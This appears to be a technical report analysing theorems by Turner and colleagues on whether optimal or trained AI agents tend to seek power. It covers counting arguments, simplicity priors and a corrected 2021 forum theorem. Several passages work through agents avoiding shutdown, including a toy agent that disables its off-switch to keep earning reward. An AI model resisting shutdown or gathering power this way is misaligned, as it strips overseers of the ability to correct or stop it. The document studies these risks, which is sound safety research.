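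The argument about DQN is convincing, since changing a reward the algorithm never receives can't change what it learns. The claim about Go-Explore is reasonable but wasn't tested for this paper. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. The first claim is plausible, because an algorithm that doesn't respond to changes in its reward is not much use. The second depends on which rewards people use. They themselves say that any reasonable algorithm that gets a reward of 1 for the initial state and 0 for everything else will learn to stay put. A more capable algorithm would learn to finish the game if the final state were rewarded instead, but its capability doesn't make people more likely to choose that reward.

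Thorstad expects his objections to the 2021 theorems to carry over to extensions like this one. Retargetability weakens one worry he mentions, that arguments about power-seeking assume that agents optimise their goals. But his objection about "motivationally inert" facts remains, because the proof still compares the goal an agent has with goals it doesn't have.

### Counting with unequal weights

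For simple goals, the most important condition in the definition is the second, that permuted goals must also be allowed goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) keeps it as an explicit requirement when restating the theorem for reward functions. If Θ contained only goals that fit on one line of code, permuting one of them might give a table of arbitrary numbers that no single line could produce. The permuted goal would then be outside Θ, and the counting argument would fail.

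A simplicity prior is less strict, since it makes complicated goals less likely without forbidding them. To handle this, give every goal θ a weight w(θ) ≥ 0, with a finite total. Suppose n fixed permutations turn every A-choosing goal into B-choosing goals, and that different permutations never produce the same goal, as in condition 3. Suppose also that there are numbers q₁, …, qₙ such that, for every A-choosing θ,

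w(φᵢ·θ) ≥ qᵢ·w(θ).

Let W(A) and W(B) be the total weights of the A-choosing and B-choosing goals. The permuted goals are all B-choosing and none appears twice, so W(B) is at least the sum of their weights. The goals produced by φᵢ have a total weight of at least qᵢ·W(A). Adding up the n batches gives

W(B) ≥ (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)·W(A).

This report derives the inequality by directly extending Turner and Tadepalli's proof; they don't state it themselves. With equal weights, every qᵢ is 1, which gives back their factor of n. If φᵢ sends some A-choosing goal of positive weight to a forbidden goal, which has weight 0, then qᵢ must be 0 and that permutation contributes nothing. Between these extremes, unequal weights relax or break the second condition to varying degrees.

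Unlike Theorem 3.6, the inequality compares total weights across all orbits, so when the weights are probabilities, it is about probability. If Q is the sum of the qᵢ and we ignore ties, the B-choosing goals have at least Q/(1 + Q) of the total weight, which is at least half when Q is at least 1.

The toy machine from the first section gave weights of 1/4 to "off" and 1/16 to each fruit. Each swap divides the weight by four, so q₁ = q₂ = 1/4 and Q = 1/2. The guaranteed share is 1/3, which equals the probability of continuing found earlier.

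A large number of options can make up for small values of qᵢ. Suppose a designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown starts from equal weights, checks every goal, and throws out nine in ten of the B-choosing ones at random. On average this reduces each B-choosing goal's weight to a tenth, so every qᵢ is 1/10. With two fruits, Q is 0.2 and the guaranteed share of B-choosing goals is 1/6. With a hundred fruits, Q is 10 and the share is 10/11, or about 91%.

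The bound can be pessimistic because each qᵢ must hold in the worst case. Suppose the agent is the maximiser and the six rows of the table have weights 0.3, 0.1, 0.15, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15. Swapping "off" with "cherry" halves the weight of the first row and doubles that of the second, so q₁ is only 1/2. Swapping "off" with "apple" halves the weight of the first row and leaves that of the second unchanged, so q₂ is also 1/2. The inequality therefore guarantees only that continuing has at least as much weight as shutdown, while the actual weights are 0.6 for continuing and 0.4 for shutdown.

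Some goals have no usable permutation. For example, if all four items in Montezuma's Revenge are worth nothing, permuting their values changes nothing. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this all-zero goal from their analysis of learning because, without any reward, the learning algorithm's biases would keep the agent in the first room. If all goals have equal weight, it is only one of a vast number, but its description is about as short as possible, so a simplicity prior may give it a lot of weight.

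The inequality can allow for such exceptions. If A-choosing goals with a total weight of e have no usable permutations, the proof still works for the others and gives

W(B) ≥ Q·(W(A) − e).

With Q = 2, a total weight of 1 and no ties, the guaranteed share of B-choosing goals falls from 2/3 to 2/3·(1 − e). That share is less than half when e exceeds 1/4, so a single goal with slightly more than a quarter of the weight is enough to remove the guarantee of a majority.

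## Turner's 2021 theorem for simplicity priors and its correction

Before there was a theorem, Turner suggested that simple goals might favour power-seeking. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread of short forum posts, the AI researcher Ngo had questioned the claim that "most" utility functions give agents strong reasons to survive and gather resources. Turner replied that if utility functions with shorter programs count for more, the functions that lead to power-seeking "might have most of the measure", meaning most of the probability.

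Ngo's doubt came from agents that take many of their actions at random. Such an agent is easy to program, but any utility function it maximises has to fit every random move, so the function grows as the agent runs. An agent with a short description can therefore have a goal that takes a long description, and a simplicity prior over goals gives agents like Ngo's very little weight.

Turner's reason for the suggestion was that simple reward functions usually add up rewards step by step, and they can't grade every possible history of the universe separately, so an agent can often earn points the same way repeatedly. Once it has found a way to do so, it does better by staying in operation. This argument is sensible for a game with pellets, but it has little force in the off-switch environment, where "1 at off, 0 elsewhere" is about as short as "1 at cherry, 0 elsewhere" and the agent collects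 either reward forever.

The theorem that Turner published in a forum post in June 2021 relies instead on the fact that a relabelled goal is not much harder to describe than the original. It assumes nothing about the content of simple goals. Turner introduced the idea with Minesweeper. Suppose that for every square (x, y) on the board, either that square or its mirror image (y, x) hides a mine. If a short program picks a safe square, a slightly longer program can run the short one, swap the two coordinates and hit a mine. The simplest safe program therefore cannot be much simpler than the simplest unsafe one.

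### The theorem and its proof

Take an environment, a state and two actions that meet the conditions of Proposition 6.9 or Theorem 6.13, so that some permutation φ copies the options of the weaker action into those of the power-seeking one. Fix a reference machine, and let P be its simplicity prior over computable reward functions. The theorem compares two sets:

- NPS, the computable reward functions for which the given non-power-seeking action is strictly optimal;
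- PS, the computable reward functions for which seeking power is strictly optimal.

It states that

P(PS) ≥ 2^(−(K(φ) + O(1))) · P(NPS),

where O(1) stands for a number of bits that depends on the reference machine but not on the reward function or on φ.

In the off-switch environment at γ = 1, NPS contains the reward functions that give "off" more than either fruit, and PS contains those that give at least one fruit more than "off". The permutation φ can swap "off" and "cherry". Reward functions that leave the two actions tied, such as a constant reward, belong to neither set. The proof would fail if they counted as NPS, because permuting a constant reward leaves it unchanged.

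The proof is short.

1. If R is in NPS, then φR is in PS. This is the involution argument again.
2. Different members of NPS have different partners under φ, so the partners' weights add up to at most P(PS).
3. Let p be any program that outputs R, and q the shortest program that outputs φ. Write a fixed piece of code h that runs the next program on the tape to get a permutation, runs the one after that to get a reward function, and applies the permutation to the reward function. Then the string hqp is a program for φR. The machine can tell where q ends and p begins because its programs form a prefix-free set.
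4. The new program is |h| + K(φ) bits longer than p, so its weight is 2^(−(K(φ) + |h|)) times that of p. Different programs p give different strings hqp. Adding up over all programs for R gives P(φR) ≥ 2^(−(K(φ) + |h|)) · P(R).
5. Adding up over all R in NPS, and using step 2, gives the theorem, with |h| as the O(1).

Turner's own sketch compares K(φR) with K(R) instead of going program by program, which changes only the constant. The result is the single-permutation case of the weighted counting inequality for retargetable agents, with q₁ = 2^(−(K(φ) + |h|)).

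### What a cost of 15 bits guarantees

If φ and the fixed code together take 15 bits, which would be very short in any ordinary programming language, the theorem guarantees that PS has at least 1/32,768 of the weight of NPS. If ties have no weight, the probability of power-seeking is then at least about 0.003%. Even if φ and the fixed code took only one bit, the guaranteed minimum probability would be only one third.

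Turner described the result as giving power-seeking a "non-negligible" probability, and admitted that the bound seems rather weak. The description has a further problem, because φ is its own inverse and so the proof also works in reverse. In the off-switch environment, if a reward function makes one fruit strictly better than both other outcomes, swapping that fruit with "off" gives a reward function that favours shutdown. If each swap takes 15 bits to describe, NPS has at least 1/32,768 of the weight of the reward functions that favour cherries, and likewise of those that favour apples, so it has at least 1/65,536 of their combined weight. Shutdown therefore has a non-negligible probability too, in almost the same sense, and the agent's extra option changes the bound only by a factor of two.

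A weak bound can still be useful for comparing power-seeking goals with far more complicated ones. One commenter on the post tried to compare them with aligned goals, meaning goals that match what people want. Suppose the simplest reward function is at least 20 bits simpler than the simplest aligned one. If permuting a reward function adds 15 bits to its complexity, some power-seeking reward function is at least 5 bits simpler than any aligned one, so it has at least 32 times the weight of the simplest aligned one. Turner replied that the simplest reward function is probably constant, and that permuting a constant function doesn't make it favour any action. The commenter then proposed starting from the simplest function that doesn't leave everything tied. That seems to work, provided this function favours one of the two actions being compared and is still more than 15 bits simpler than any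 aligned one. But the 20 bits were a guess, and an aligned reward function may itself be power-seeking.

### The permutation needs a description

In the Minesweeper example, "swap the coordinates" is the same instruction for every board, but in the theorem φ depends on the environment. The first version of Turner's post mistakenly treated the extra program length needed for permuting as a constant that was the same for all environments. It reasoned that a program can find φ by going through all the permutations of the states, testing each against the conditions of the relevant theorem, and outputting the first one that passes, and that the same search program works in every environment.

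But the search program needs an environment as input, and K(φ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs φ with no input. The program therefore has to include a description of the environment. Turner's correction, posted in the comments, points out that if inputs didn't count, every string would have a tiny description length, because a short program that copies its input can output any string. The corrected bound gets weaker as environments get more complicated.

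How much the guarantee weakens depends on which permutation φ the theorem needs. If a deterministic environment has 1,000 states and four actions, and its transitions follow no pattern, describing it takes about 40,000 bits. A program that searches for φ would have to include that description, so it is shorter to specify φ by its position in a list of all 1000! permutations, which takes about 8,530 bits. The guaranteed ratio is then about 1 in 10^2568, which is too small to be useful. The guarantee is much stronger for a large environment with a short description, such as a regular grid, because the search program can include the whole description in a few bits.

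The guarantee for shutdown weakens less. Corollary 6.14 requires only a swap between the shutdown state and one other state where the agent can stay forever. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 states, so a program that has already computed the table of rewards needs 19 more bits to specify which two entries to swap. Leaving aside the fixed code, this guarantees a ratio of 1/524,288, however irregular the transitions are. The ratio is still not a constant, since it shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of states, but it doesn't depend on a 40,000-bit description of the environment.

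### Shah's proposal and retraction

The theorem uses a single permutation, although most environments of interest have many that would work. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had given Turner feedback on the result, thought this would make a large difference. Under a later post by Turner, a reader asked whether the power-seeking results would "go out the window" under a Kolmogorov prior or something else more realistic. Shah answered that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. He argued that for every reward function that doesn't favour power-seeking, one could construct N others that do, each at most a small constant more complicated than the original.

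If this were right, it would settle the question. With N equal to a million and each variant taking 10 more bits to describe than the original, the variants together would have nearly a thousand times the original's weight.

Another commenter objected that the variants can't all have such short descriptions. If it takes n bits to specify a permutation, each variant has only 2^(−n) of the original's weight, so N variants outweigh the original only if n is smaller than log₂ N. But n bits can distinguish at most 2^n permutations. A million variants need about 20 bits each, which cancels the advantage of having a million of them.

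Shah accepted this and revised the added program length to a constant plus a term of order log N, which specified how many times to apply the permutation. Power-seeking would then be at worst slightly less probable than the alternative, and Shah did not expect that bound to be tight. The commenter replied that applying any of the permutations in these theorems twice undoes it, so there is no point in applying one repeatedly. The commenter also objected that the "small constant" was the length of a program that had to contain the whole environment, so it could be arbitrarily large. Even for a very simple environment, the commenter estimated it at well over 100 bits. The proof would then guarantee the constructed reward functions less than 2^(−100) of the original weight, though they might have more.

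Shah then retracted the claim and marked the original paragraph as wrong. Shah still thought similar results were likely to hold in practice, but that the case for them was weaker and the effect probably weaker too.

100 bits looks too high for shutdown, where a program can specify two states without containing the environment or checking any conditions. But the objection about log₂ N doesn't depend on that figure and can't be avoided.

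Turner also defended Shah's conclusion, on different grounds. The later post dealt with utility functions over whole histories of actions and observations. Turner argued that a simplicity prior wouldn't change the qualitative results for such functions, because a fairly short program can reward any chosen action at any chosen time. That may be true, but Turner's result for these functions in deterministic environments was that they show no tendency towards power-seeking, because equally many histories follow every action. The defence therefore doesn't support the idea that simple goals favour power.

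### Why more permutations can't prove a majority

The commenter's objection is a special case of a general limit. Suppose that φ₁, …, φₙ each turn every member of NPS into a member of PS, and that different permutations never produce the same reward function. No set of permutations could be more favourable than this. Step 4 of the proof applies to each of them, and the weighted counting inequality gives

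P(PS) ≥ 2^(−|h|) · (2^(−K(φ₁)) + … + 2^(−K(φₙ))) · P(NPS).

The shortest programs for φ₁, …, φₙ are n different programs from a prefix-free set, so by Kraft's inequality the sum in brackets is at most 1. It is strictly less than 1 because the machine also has programs for other things. The factor in front of P(NPS) is therefore less than 1, and the guaranteed share of PS is less than one half. Adding permutations can raise this bound, but no number of them is enough to prove a majority this way.

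The coin-flip picture from the first section makes this less surprising. To produce a permuted version of R, the random bits must first encode h and a program for one of the permutations, then a program for R. However many suitable permutations there are, the chance that the bits encode one of them first is less than 1, so all the versions produced this way are together less likely than R itself.

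A toy machine can almost reach this limit. Suppose the off-switch environment has 1,000 fruits instead of two, and the only reward functions are those that give 1 at a single outcome and 0 everywhere else. The goal "off" has the one-bit program 0, and each fruit has an 11-bit program, a 1 followed by a ten-bit number. "Off" then has a weight of 1/2, and each fruit has a weight of 1/2,048, for a total of 0.488 across the fruits. The agent continues with probability 0.49. Under IID rewards from a continuous distribution, it would continue with probability 1,000/1,001. Adding more fruits would require longer numbers, and the programs that begin with 1 could never have a total weight of more than 1/2.

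This is only a limit on what the permutation argument can prove, and the actual weights may be quite different. If all 1,001 goals had ten-bit programs, continuing would have 99.9% of the weight. The permutation argument can't determine which of these two machines a real universal machine resembles. Turner gave two reasons why the theorem doesn't show that PS has at least as much weight as NPS. Certain universal machines might make non-power-seeking reward functions especially easy to express, and the proof ignores how many more options the power-seeking action offers.

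### Giving every program the environment

The search for φ was not allowed because it used the environment without counting the length of the environment's description. One way to repair the theorem is to give every program, including those for goals that favour shutdown, access to the environment without adding to the program's length. Let E describe the environment, the state and the two actions in question, and put E on a separate read-only tape. K(x | E) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x with this tape available, and the new prior gives each reward function R a weight of roughly 2^(−K(R | E)).

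The brute-force search now does what Turner first wanted. An environment with n states has n! permutations and a finite number of deterministic policies, so the search ends as long as each test ends. Each test has to decide whether the numbers in two lists are exactly equal. A program can do this if all transition probabilities are rational, because the entries are then rational at γ = 1 and ratios of polynomials in γ with rational coefficients at other discount rates. With arbitrary real probabilities, the search might not finish. Some real numbers have no finite description, and even for those that a program can compute to any accuracy, no general procedure can decide whether two of them are equal.

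For environments with rational probabilities that meet the conditions, K(φ | E) is therefore at most s, the length of the search program, and s is the same for all of them. (The search may take an absurdly long time, but description length takes no account of that.) The proof then goes through as before, with the tape available throughout:

P(PS | E) ≥ 2^(−(s + O(1))) · P(NPS | E).

The exponent is now independent of the environment, as the first version of the post had said, but the prior has changed. The new prior is arguably better suited to goals, because a designer who writes a reward function for an existing simulator, or an agent that already has a model of its surroundings, can describe a goal without describing the environment again.

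It still doesn't give power-seeking goals a majority. The search program has to list permutations and check a fairly complicated definition. If this takes 100 bits, the guaranteed ratio is about 1 in 10^30, much lower than the ratio from the 19-bit swap. The tape also shortens the swap program, which can find the terminal states by reading E instead of storing their positions. But Kraft's inequality still holds with the tape, so combining all the available permutations again guarantees less than half.

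Dominance, Levin's lower bound on the simplicity prior, gives a guarantee of this kind without any permutations. With E on the tape, a fixed program can read the number of states and spread weight over IID rewards on a fine grid of fractions. The simplicity prior then gives power-seeking goals at least a fixed fraction, the same in every environment, of the probability they have under IID rewards. This works even in the version of the off switch where the agent gets the wrong fruit one time in ten, although no permutation meets the theorem's conditions there. So the result about simplicity priors depends surprisingly little on the symmetry between options, which was essential to the orbit theorems.

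### Is the bound loose?

Turner expected the true weight of power-seeking goals to exceed the bound by several orders of magnitude, and the post argues that these goals may well have a "significant chunk" of the probability. Turner has since disowned the post's wider speculation but not its mathematics.

Part of the case is that the proof counts only one way of writing a power-seeking goal, which is to permute a goal that favours shutdown. A program for "1 at cherry" doesn't have to mention "off". Turner is surely right about this, and the bound must be loose for a great many goals. Swapping two entries in a table of 1,000 random bits gives another table with no pattern, and its shortest description is typically about as long as the original's, not 19 bits longer. This also makes some sense of Turner's remark that most of the individual goals of interest have probabilities below one in a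 trillion, which corresponds to descriptions of about 40 bits or more, since complicated goals have more room for a swap that doesn't lengthen the description.

Still, the existence of other programs for PS shows only that PS has more weight than the theorem guarantees, not that it outweighs NPS. Goals that favour shutdown have direct programs too, and their patternless tables stay just as complicated when a swap turns them into power-seeking ones.

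Turner also pointed out that n states have n! permutations, and that for any reward function in NPS, at least half of them produce a reward function for which power-seeking is at least weakly optimal. It does seem implausible that all of these permutations are complicated, but for any one starting goal, the guaranteed contributions from all n! permutations still add up to less than the weight of the goal itself. The figure n! also greatly overstates the number of distinct goals. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to one of 1,000 states has an orbit of 1,000 members, each produced by 999! permutations. The sum could exceed the limit from Kraft's inequality only if many of the permuted goals had descriptions shorter than "permute R in this way", which is the argument from direct programs again.

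Turner also drew a warning from the weakness of the bound. If the bound were nearly tight, almost all the weight would be on goals that favour the weaker option. Applying φ to the whole prior would move that weight onto power-seeking goals, since φ sends every member of NPS into PS. The permuted simplicity prior would then favour power-seeking with extremely high probability. This is correct, but it concerns a different prior from the one in the theorem, and it is worrying only if mistakes in specifying a reward tend to act like permutations. Turner thought that this was often a reasonable way to think about them, though not always. For example, giving "off" the reward meant for "cherry" is a mistake of this kind, but forgetting to penalise broken vases is not.

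The suggestion in Ngo's thread that power-seeking goals have most of the weight therefore remains a conjecture. Turner's theorem shows that their weight is at least a definite fraction of the weight of the goals that favour the weaker action. Shah's attempt to show that power-seeking goals outweigh those goals failed for a reason that applies to every argument of the same form. A proof would need to use what the shortest programs output, as Turner did informally in his original remark about earning points again and again.

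## When a few very short programs carry much of the weight

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a few very short programs can outweigh all the others together. If they do, a general theorem about simple goals is unnecessary, because one could list the shortest reward programs for a given machine, check which favour shutdown, and add up the weights.

### Four programs for three outcomes

One example uses the off-switch environment at γ = 1 and a machine with only four programs. Program 0 outputs a reward function that is the same in every state. The other three programs depend on the order in which we list the outcomes "off", "cherry" and "apple". Program 10 gives a reward of 1 to the first outcome on the list and 0 to everything else. Programs 110 and 1110 do the same for the second and third outcomes, respectively.

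The four weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 15/16. The remaining 1/16 belongs to coin-flip sequences that begin with 1111, which the machine does not use yet.

| Place of "off" on the list | Weight of goals strictly favouring "off" | Weight of goals strictly favouring survival |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16 |
| Second | 1/8 | 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16 |
| Third | 1/16 | 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 |

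The constant reward has half the weight in every row, but it leaves all the outcomes tied and so counts for neither side.

The weighted counting inequality gives the same figures. When "off" is at the top of the list, swapping it with the second outcome reduces the weight from 1/4 to 1/8, and swapping it with the third reduces it from 1/4 to 1/16. So q₁ = 1/2, q₂ = 1/4 and Q = 3/4, and the bound is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. When "off" is at the bottom, the swaps multiply the weight by 4 and by 2, so Q = 6 and the bound is 6 × 1/16 = 3/8. The inequality is exact here because every goal that favours a fruit is a swapped version of the single goal that favours "off".

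The order of the list is arbitrary, since it depends on how somebody wrote the outcomes down. Averaging over all six orders gives survival twice the weight of shutdown, the same ratio as equal weighting. But shutdown still outweighs survival in the two orders that put "off" first. Adding more fruits to the end of those lists does not change this, because survival's total of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 and so on never reaches shutdown's 1/4.

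The machine with four programs is not universal, as a real simplicity prior requires, but the unused 1/16 of the weight can be used to make it so. When the machine reads 1111, it runs an ordinary universal machine on the bits that follow. It can then run every program of the ordinary machine, with four extra bits added to each. Chaitin (1975), in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, builds a universal machine in much the same way. His machine counts the zeros before the first 1 on its tape and uses that number to choose which other machine to simulate.

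When "off" comes first, the goals favouring survival have a weight of 3/16 plus part of the extra 1/16, so less than 1/4 in total, while those favouring shutdown have at least 1/4. When "off" comes last, the goals favouring survival have at least 3/8 and those favouring shutdown have at most 1/8. Both results hold whatever the longer programs output. In the first case, the universal machine gives power-seeking goals less weight than the others, so no theorem can show that they outweigh the others under every simplicity prior.

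### The weight of longer descriptions

In this example, four goals hold at least 15/16 of the weight because the code reserved it for them. Simplicity priors need not be so concentrated. Each long description has a tiny weight, but there are so many long descriptions that the two effects nearly cancel.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a theorem that makes this exact up to constant factors. About 2^(k − K(k)) objects have a description length near k, where K(k) is the description length of the number k itself. Each of these objects has a weight of about 2^(−k), so together they have about

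2^(k − K(k)) · 2^(−k) = 2^(−K(k)).

If every string of k bits were a valid program, there could be about 2^k such objects. Requiring programs to be prefix-free lowers that number, which is why K(k) appears in the exponent.

"Near k" means an average over a few neighbouring lengths, since on some machines certain description lengths never occur. For example, if we put one or two extra bits in front of every program to make its length even, no object has an odd description length. The theorem counts objects of every kind, but it also holds for reward functions with arbitrary whole-number rewards. A fixed program can turn the j-th object into the reward function that gives j at the start state and 0 elsewhere, which changes the description length by at most a constant.

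The weight at length k falls very slowly. Chaitin proves that if f is a computable whole-number function and the sum of 2^(−f(k)) over all k is finite, then K(k) is at most f(k) plus a constant. So, up to a constant factor, 2^(−K(k)) can't fall faster than the terms of a convergent series such as 1/(k·(log k)²). Between k = 100 and k = 1,000, those terms fall by a factor of about 22, while the weight of a single goal falls by a factor of 2^900, or roughly 10^271.

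If the weights at lengths 2, 3, 4 and so on followed the series exactly, goals with descriptions of ten bits or fewer would have about 80% of the total weight. Those with descriptions longer than 1,000 bits would have about 7%, and those longer than a million bits would still have over 3%. So a few short programs could determine the result even with a long tail. The theorem doesn't fix the constant factors, so on another machine the 80% might be 20% or 99%.

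Moving to longer descriptions doesn't by itself produce a majority for or against power-seeking. Equal counting is about right for patternless rewards, but a goal can have a long description because of a single reward that doesn't affect what the agent does. Suppose the reward is 1 at "off", 0 at both fruits, and a patternless million-bit number at the start state. At γ = 1 the agent ignores the start state and shuts down. Goals of this form have at least a fixed fraction of the weight near every large description length, and so do goals with the 1 at "cherry" instead.

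### Tables of random bits

A more direct argument uses goals whose rewards are patternless everywhere. Suppose the environment has N states, every reward is 0 or 1, and the read-only tape contains N. A reward function is then a string of N bits, and every program can read N without having to encode it.

Consider a program that consists of a fixed instruction to copy the next N bits, followed by those bits. The instruction's length, c, depends on the machine but not on N. The simplicity prior therefore includes a uniform distribution over all 2^N tables, with weight 2^(−c). This is dominance again, in the version that Chaitin proves for machines with side information.

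By the same count as in the first section, fewer than one in a thousand of these tables have a description shorter than N − 10 bits. The rest, which are nearly incompressible, therefore have a total weight of at least 0.999 · 2^(−c). This bound is the same whether the environment has a thousand states or a billion.

The weight falls after the shortest programs and then rises again near the length of the full table, rather than declining steadily as length increases, because N is now on the tape. Describing the length N therefore takes only a constant number of bits, and the formula 2^(−K(k)) becomes 2^(−K(k given N)), which has a fixed lower bound at k = N.

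If N is not on the tape, each table needs about K(N) more bits to specify how many bits to copy. For N = 1,000, this is at most about 17 bits plus a constant. Chaitin's results imply that the total weight of all tables with N entries is only about 2^(−K(N)), so after dividing by that total, the patternless tables again have at least a fixed share.

For these tables, the equal-weight counting of Turner and colleagues is exact within the part of the prior that comes from the copying program. Other programs also output these tables and may favour some over others. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* limits how uneven the weights can be, because the average ratio between a table's weight under the simplicity prior and its equal share, 2^(−N), is at most 1. At most one table in a thousand can therefore have more than a thousand times its equal share. If c is 10, every table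 has at least 1/1,024 of its equal share.

The weights of 99.9% of the tables therefore agree to within a factor of about a million. This is close for strings of a thousand bits, whose weights could differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it is too loose to carry over a ratio such as two to one. So the weights are roughly equal only on a logarithmic scale, measured in bits.

### The same bound for shutdown

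In the off-switch environment at γ = 1, with rewards of 0 or 1, there are eight possible combinations of rewards for the three terminal states. Continuing is strictly better in three of them and shutdown in one, and the other four are ties. Adding states that the agent merely passes through changes none of this. The copying program therefore guarantees

P(PS) ≥ 3/8 · 2^(−c) and P(NPS) ≥ 1/8 · 2^(−c),

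with PS and NPS as in Turner's theorem. With c = 10, the guaranteed probabilities are about 0.04% and 0.01%.

The three-to-one ratio between these bounds is not good evidence for power-seeking, because both are lower bounds and each could be far below the true value. The copying program accounts for less than 0.1% of the weight.

Adding fruits lowers the minimum that the copying program guarantees for shutdown, but it is easy to write another program that always favours shutdown, no matter how many fruits there are. With 999 fruits and a grid of rewards fine enough to make ties rare, the copying program favours shutdown in only about one case in a thousand, so its guaranteed minimum is a thousandth of 2^(−c). The better program copies random bits for the reward of every other state and gives "off" a reward just above the top of the grid, so every goal it outputs favours shutdown. If the machine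 can pick out "off" with little code, for instance because it comes first in the table, the instruction for this program is only slightly longer than the plain copying instruction.

Suppose the plain instruction takes 20 bits and the one that favours "off" takes 25. Survival then has at least about 2^(−20) of the weight, and shutdown has at least 2^(−25), even though shutdown wins only one table in a thousand under equal weighting. The goals from the second program are nearly as patternless as those from the first, so incompressibility gives no reason to exclude them. The two bounds together cover less than a millionth of the weight.

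Dominance holds for every computable distribution over goals, including those under which the agent always shuts down. An argument that uses only dominance can therefore show that survival and shutdown each get a non-negligible share of the weight, but not that either gets a majority. Even a machine with a one-bit copying instruction would put only half its weight on random tables, so with two fruits and few ties the guaranteed share for survival would be 1/3.

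Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, found that, because of the same property, an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst running time when its inputs follow the simplicity prior. The phrase "the first input of length n on which this algorithm takes longest" is a short description once n is given, so that input has a fixed share of the weight at its length, however rare slow inputs are.

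Some simple sorting methods are fast on almost every list but slow on lists that are already in order. Sorted lists are a vanishingly small fraction of all lists, but they are easy to describe. A reward function that favours shutdown over 999 fruits is also rare but easy to describe. Its weight under a simplicity prior could therefore still be large, even though such functions are rare when all reward functions count equally.

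### Testing short programs

These arguments leave most of the weight unaccounted for, so it would be useful to run the short programs on an ordinary machine and look at the goals they output. No published study appears to have done this for power-seeking, either by listing short reward programs in order or by sampling them. The numerical examples all use toy codes, and the choice of code determined their results.

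In principle the calculation is simple. We run all programs side by side, and whenever one halts with a reward function, we add its weight to the total for the action it favours. Both totals can only rise towards the true weights. If one action's lead ever exceeds the combined weight of all the programs still running or not yet tried, that action has the greater true weight for that machine. For the four-program code with "off" at the bottom of its list, this happens at once. Survival leads by 3/8 to 1/16, and the programs beginning with 1111 have a combined weight of only 1/16.

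Testing the programs would be harder with an ordinary machine. By the theorem in the lecture notes, valid programs of length k also have a total weight of about 2^(−K(k)). If these weights followed the series used above, testing every string of up to 30 bits (some two billion strings) would leave about 14% of the weight untested. Testing up to 60 bits would take a billion times as many runs and reduce this to 12%.

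Random sampling should work better than going through the programs in order. Feeding the machine coin flips produces each program with the right probability, and 10,000 programs that output reward functions would be enough to estimate the shares to within about one percentage point. Programs still running at the time limit are a problem because no general method can determine which of them will eventually halt, and the goals that take longest to compute may differ from the rest. If unfinished programs made up a tenth of the sampled weight, their results could reverse a lead of five percentage points among the finished ones.

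## Simple rewards that ask nothing of the agent

On an ordinary machine, some of the shortest reward programs output functions that hardly constrain the agent. For example, "0 everywhere" is about as short as a reward function can get. A reward function is trivial if every policy satisfies it equally, or if it is fully satisfied at once without further action. If a few very short programs have much of the total weight, trivial functions may determine whether simple goals favour power-seeking, and they don't all shift the result in the same direction.

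### What the simplest goals make optimal

The table gives the best first action for each goal in the off-switch environment. Some of these goals are as short as the trivial ones but do favour one action.

| Reward | γ below 1 | γ = 1 (average reward) |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every state | Tied | Tied |
| 1 at "off", 0 elsewhere | Shut down | Shut down |
| 0 at "off", 1 elsewhere | Continue | Continue |
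| 1 at the present state (start), 0 elsewhere | Tied | Tied |
| 1 for always taking the action that shuts down at the start | Shut down | Tied |
| 1 for always taking the action that continues at the start | Continue | Tied |
| 1 at the stop-over state, 0 elsewhere | Continue | Tied |

A constant reward leaves everything tied in every environment, so open options are worth nothing to the agent and cost it nothing.

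A reward for being off makes shutdown strictly better than keeping options open, but its negation is almost as short and makes shutdown the worst choice. This gives a version of Turner's theorem for shutdown that needs no permutation. Suppose shutting down leads to one fixed result, and a reward function R makes that result strictly better than anything the agent can get by continuing. Then −R makes it strictly worse. A program for −R needs only a fixed instruction, "negate the output of the next program", in front of a program for R. If that instruction takes 5 bits, the reward functions that strictly favour continuing have at least 1/32 of the weight of those that strictly favour shutdown. This bound holds in every environment because the instruction doesn't depend on the environment, but it is far too low to show that most of the weight favours continuing.

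A reward for the present state is tied in the table only because the agent can't stay at the start. Where it can stay, staying is strictly optimal. In the earlier row of four states, an agent rewarded in the first state never moves on, which also happens to keep its POWER as high as possible, because all its options remain open.

An agent with this goal may need to do more than stand still if someone might interfere. Suppose it earns 1 per step for standing on a certain spot, and at each step there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off. It can also leave the spot for one step to disable the switch, then return for good. Standing still is worth 1/(1 − 0.9γ), and disabling the switch first is worth 1 + γ²/(1 − γ). The second is larger once γ exceeds about 0.72. So an agent that only wants to stand still may have a reason to resist shutdown if it is patient enough.

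Rewarding a fixed action requires a reward function on pairs of states and actions, whereas Turner and colleagues put rewards on states alone. In their model a terminal state still has actions, all of which lead back to it, so the agent can keep collecting this reward after shutdown. The result for γ below 1 then depends only on which action the modeller happened to reward. If we assume instead that a switched-off agent earns nothing, the agent gains a reason to survive. An agent rewarded for the action that shuts it down gets 1 by taking it now. If it first takes an action that keeps it running, it can take the rewarded action at every later step without shutting down, for a total of γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 when γ is above 1/2.

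The last row describes a goal that the agent completes in one easy step. The agent has a strict reason to reach the stop-over state, and after that nothing it does matters. If the step sometimes failed and the agent could retry, it would have a reason to stay on only until it succeeded.

### How much of the answer is ties

There are eight ways to assign rewards of 0 or 1 to "off", "cherry" and "apple". At γ = 1, three of them strictly favour survival, one strictly favours shutdown and four are ties. The ties are the two constant functions and the two that assign 1 to "off" and exactly one fruit.

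If ties count, power-seeking is optimal for 7/8 of the functions and shutdown for 5/8. These add up to more than 1 because a tied function counts for both actions. If ties don't count, the fractions are 3/8 for power-seeking and 1/8 for shutdown.

Turner and colleagues use both conventions. Their optimality probability includes ties, which gives the higher figures, and their definition of "most" excludes them. Counting ties adds the same amount to both sides, so it can't change which side wins (7/8 − 5/8 = 3/8 − 1/8), but it does change how impressive the result sounds.

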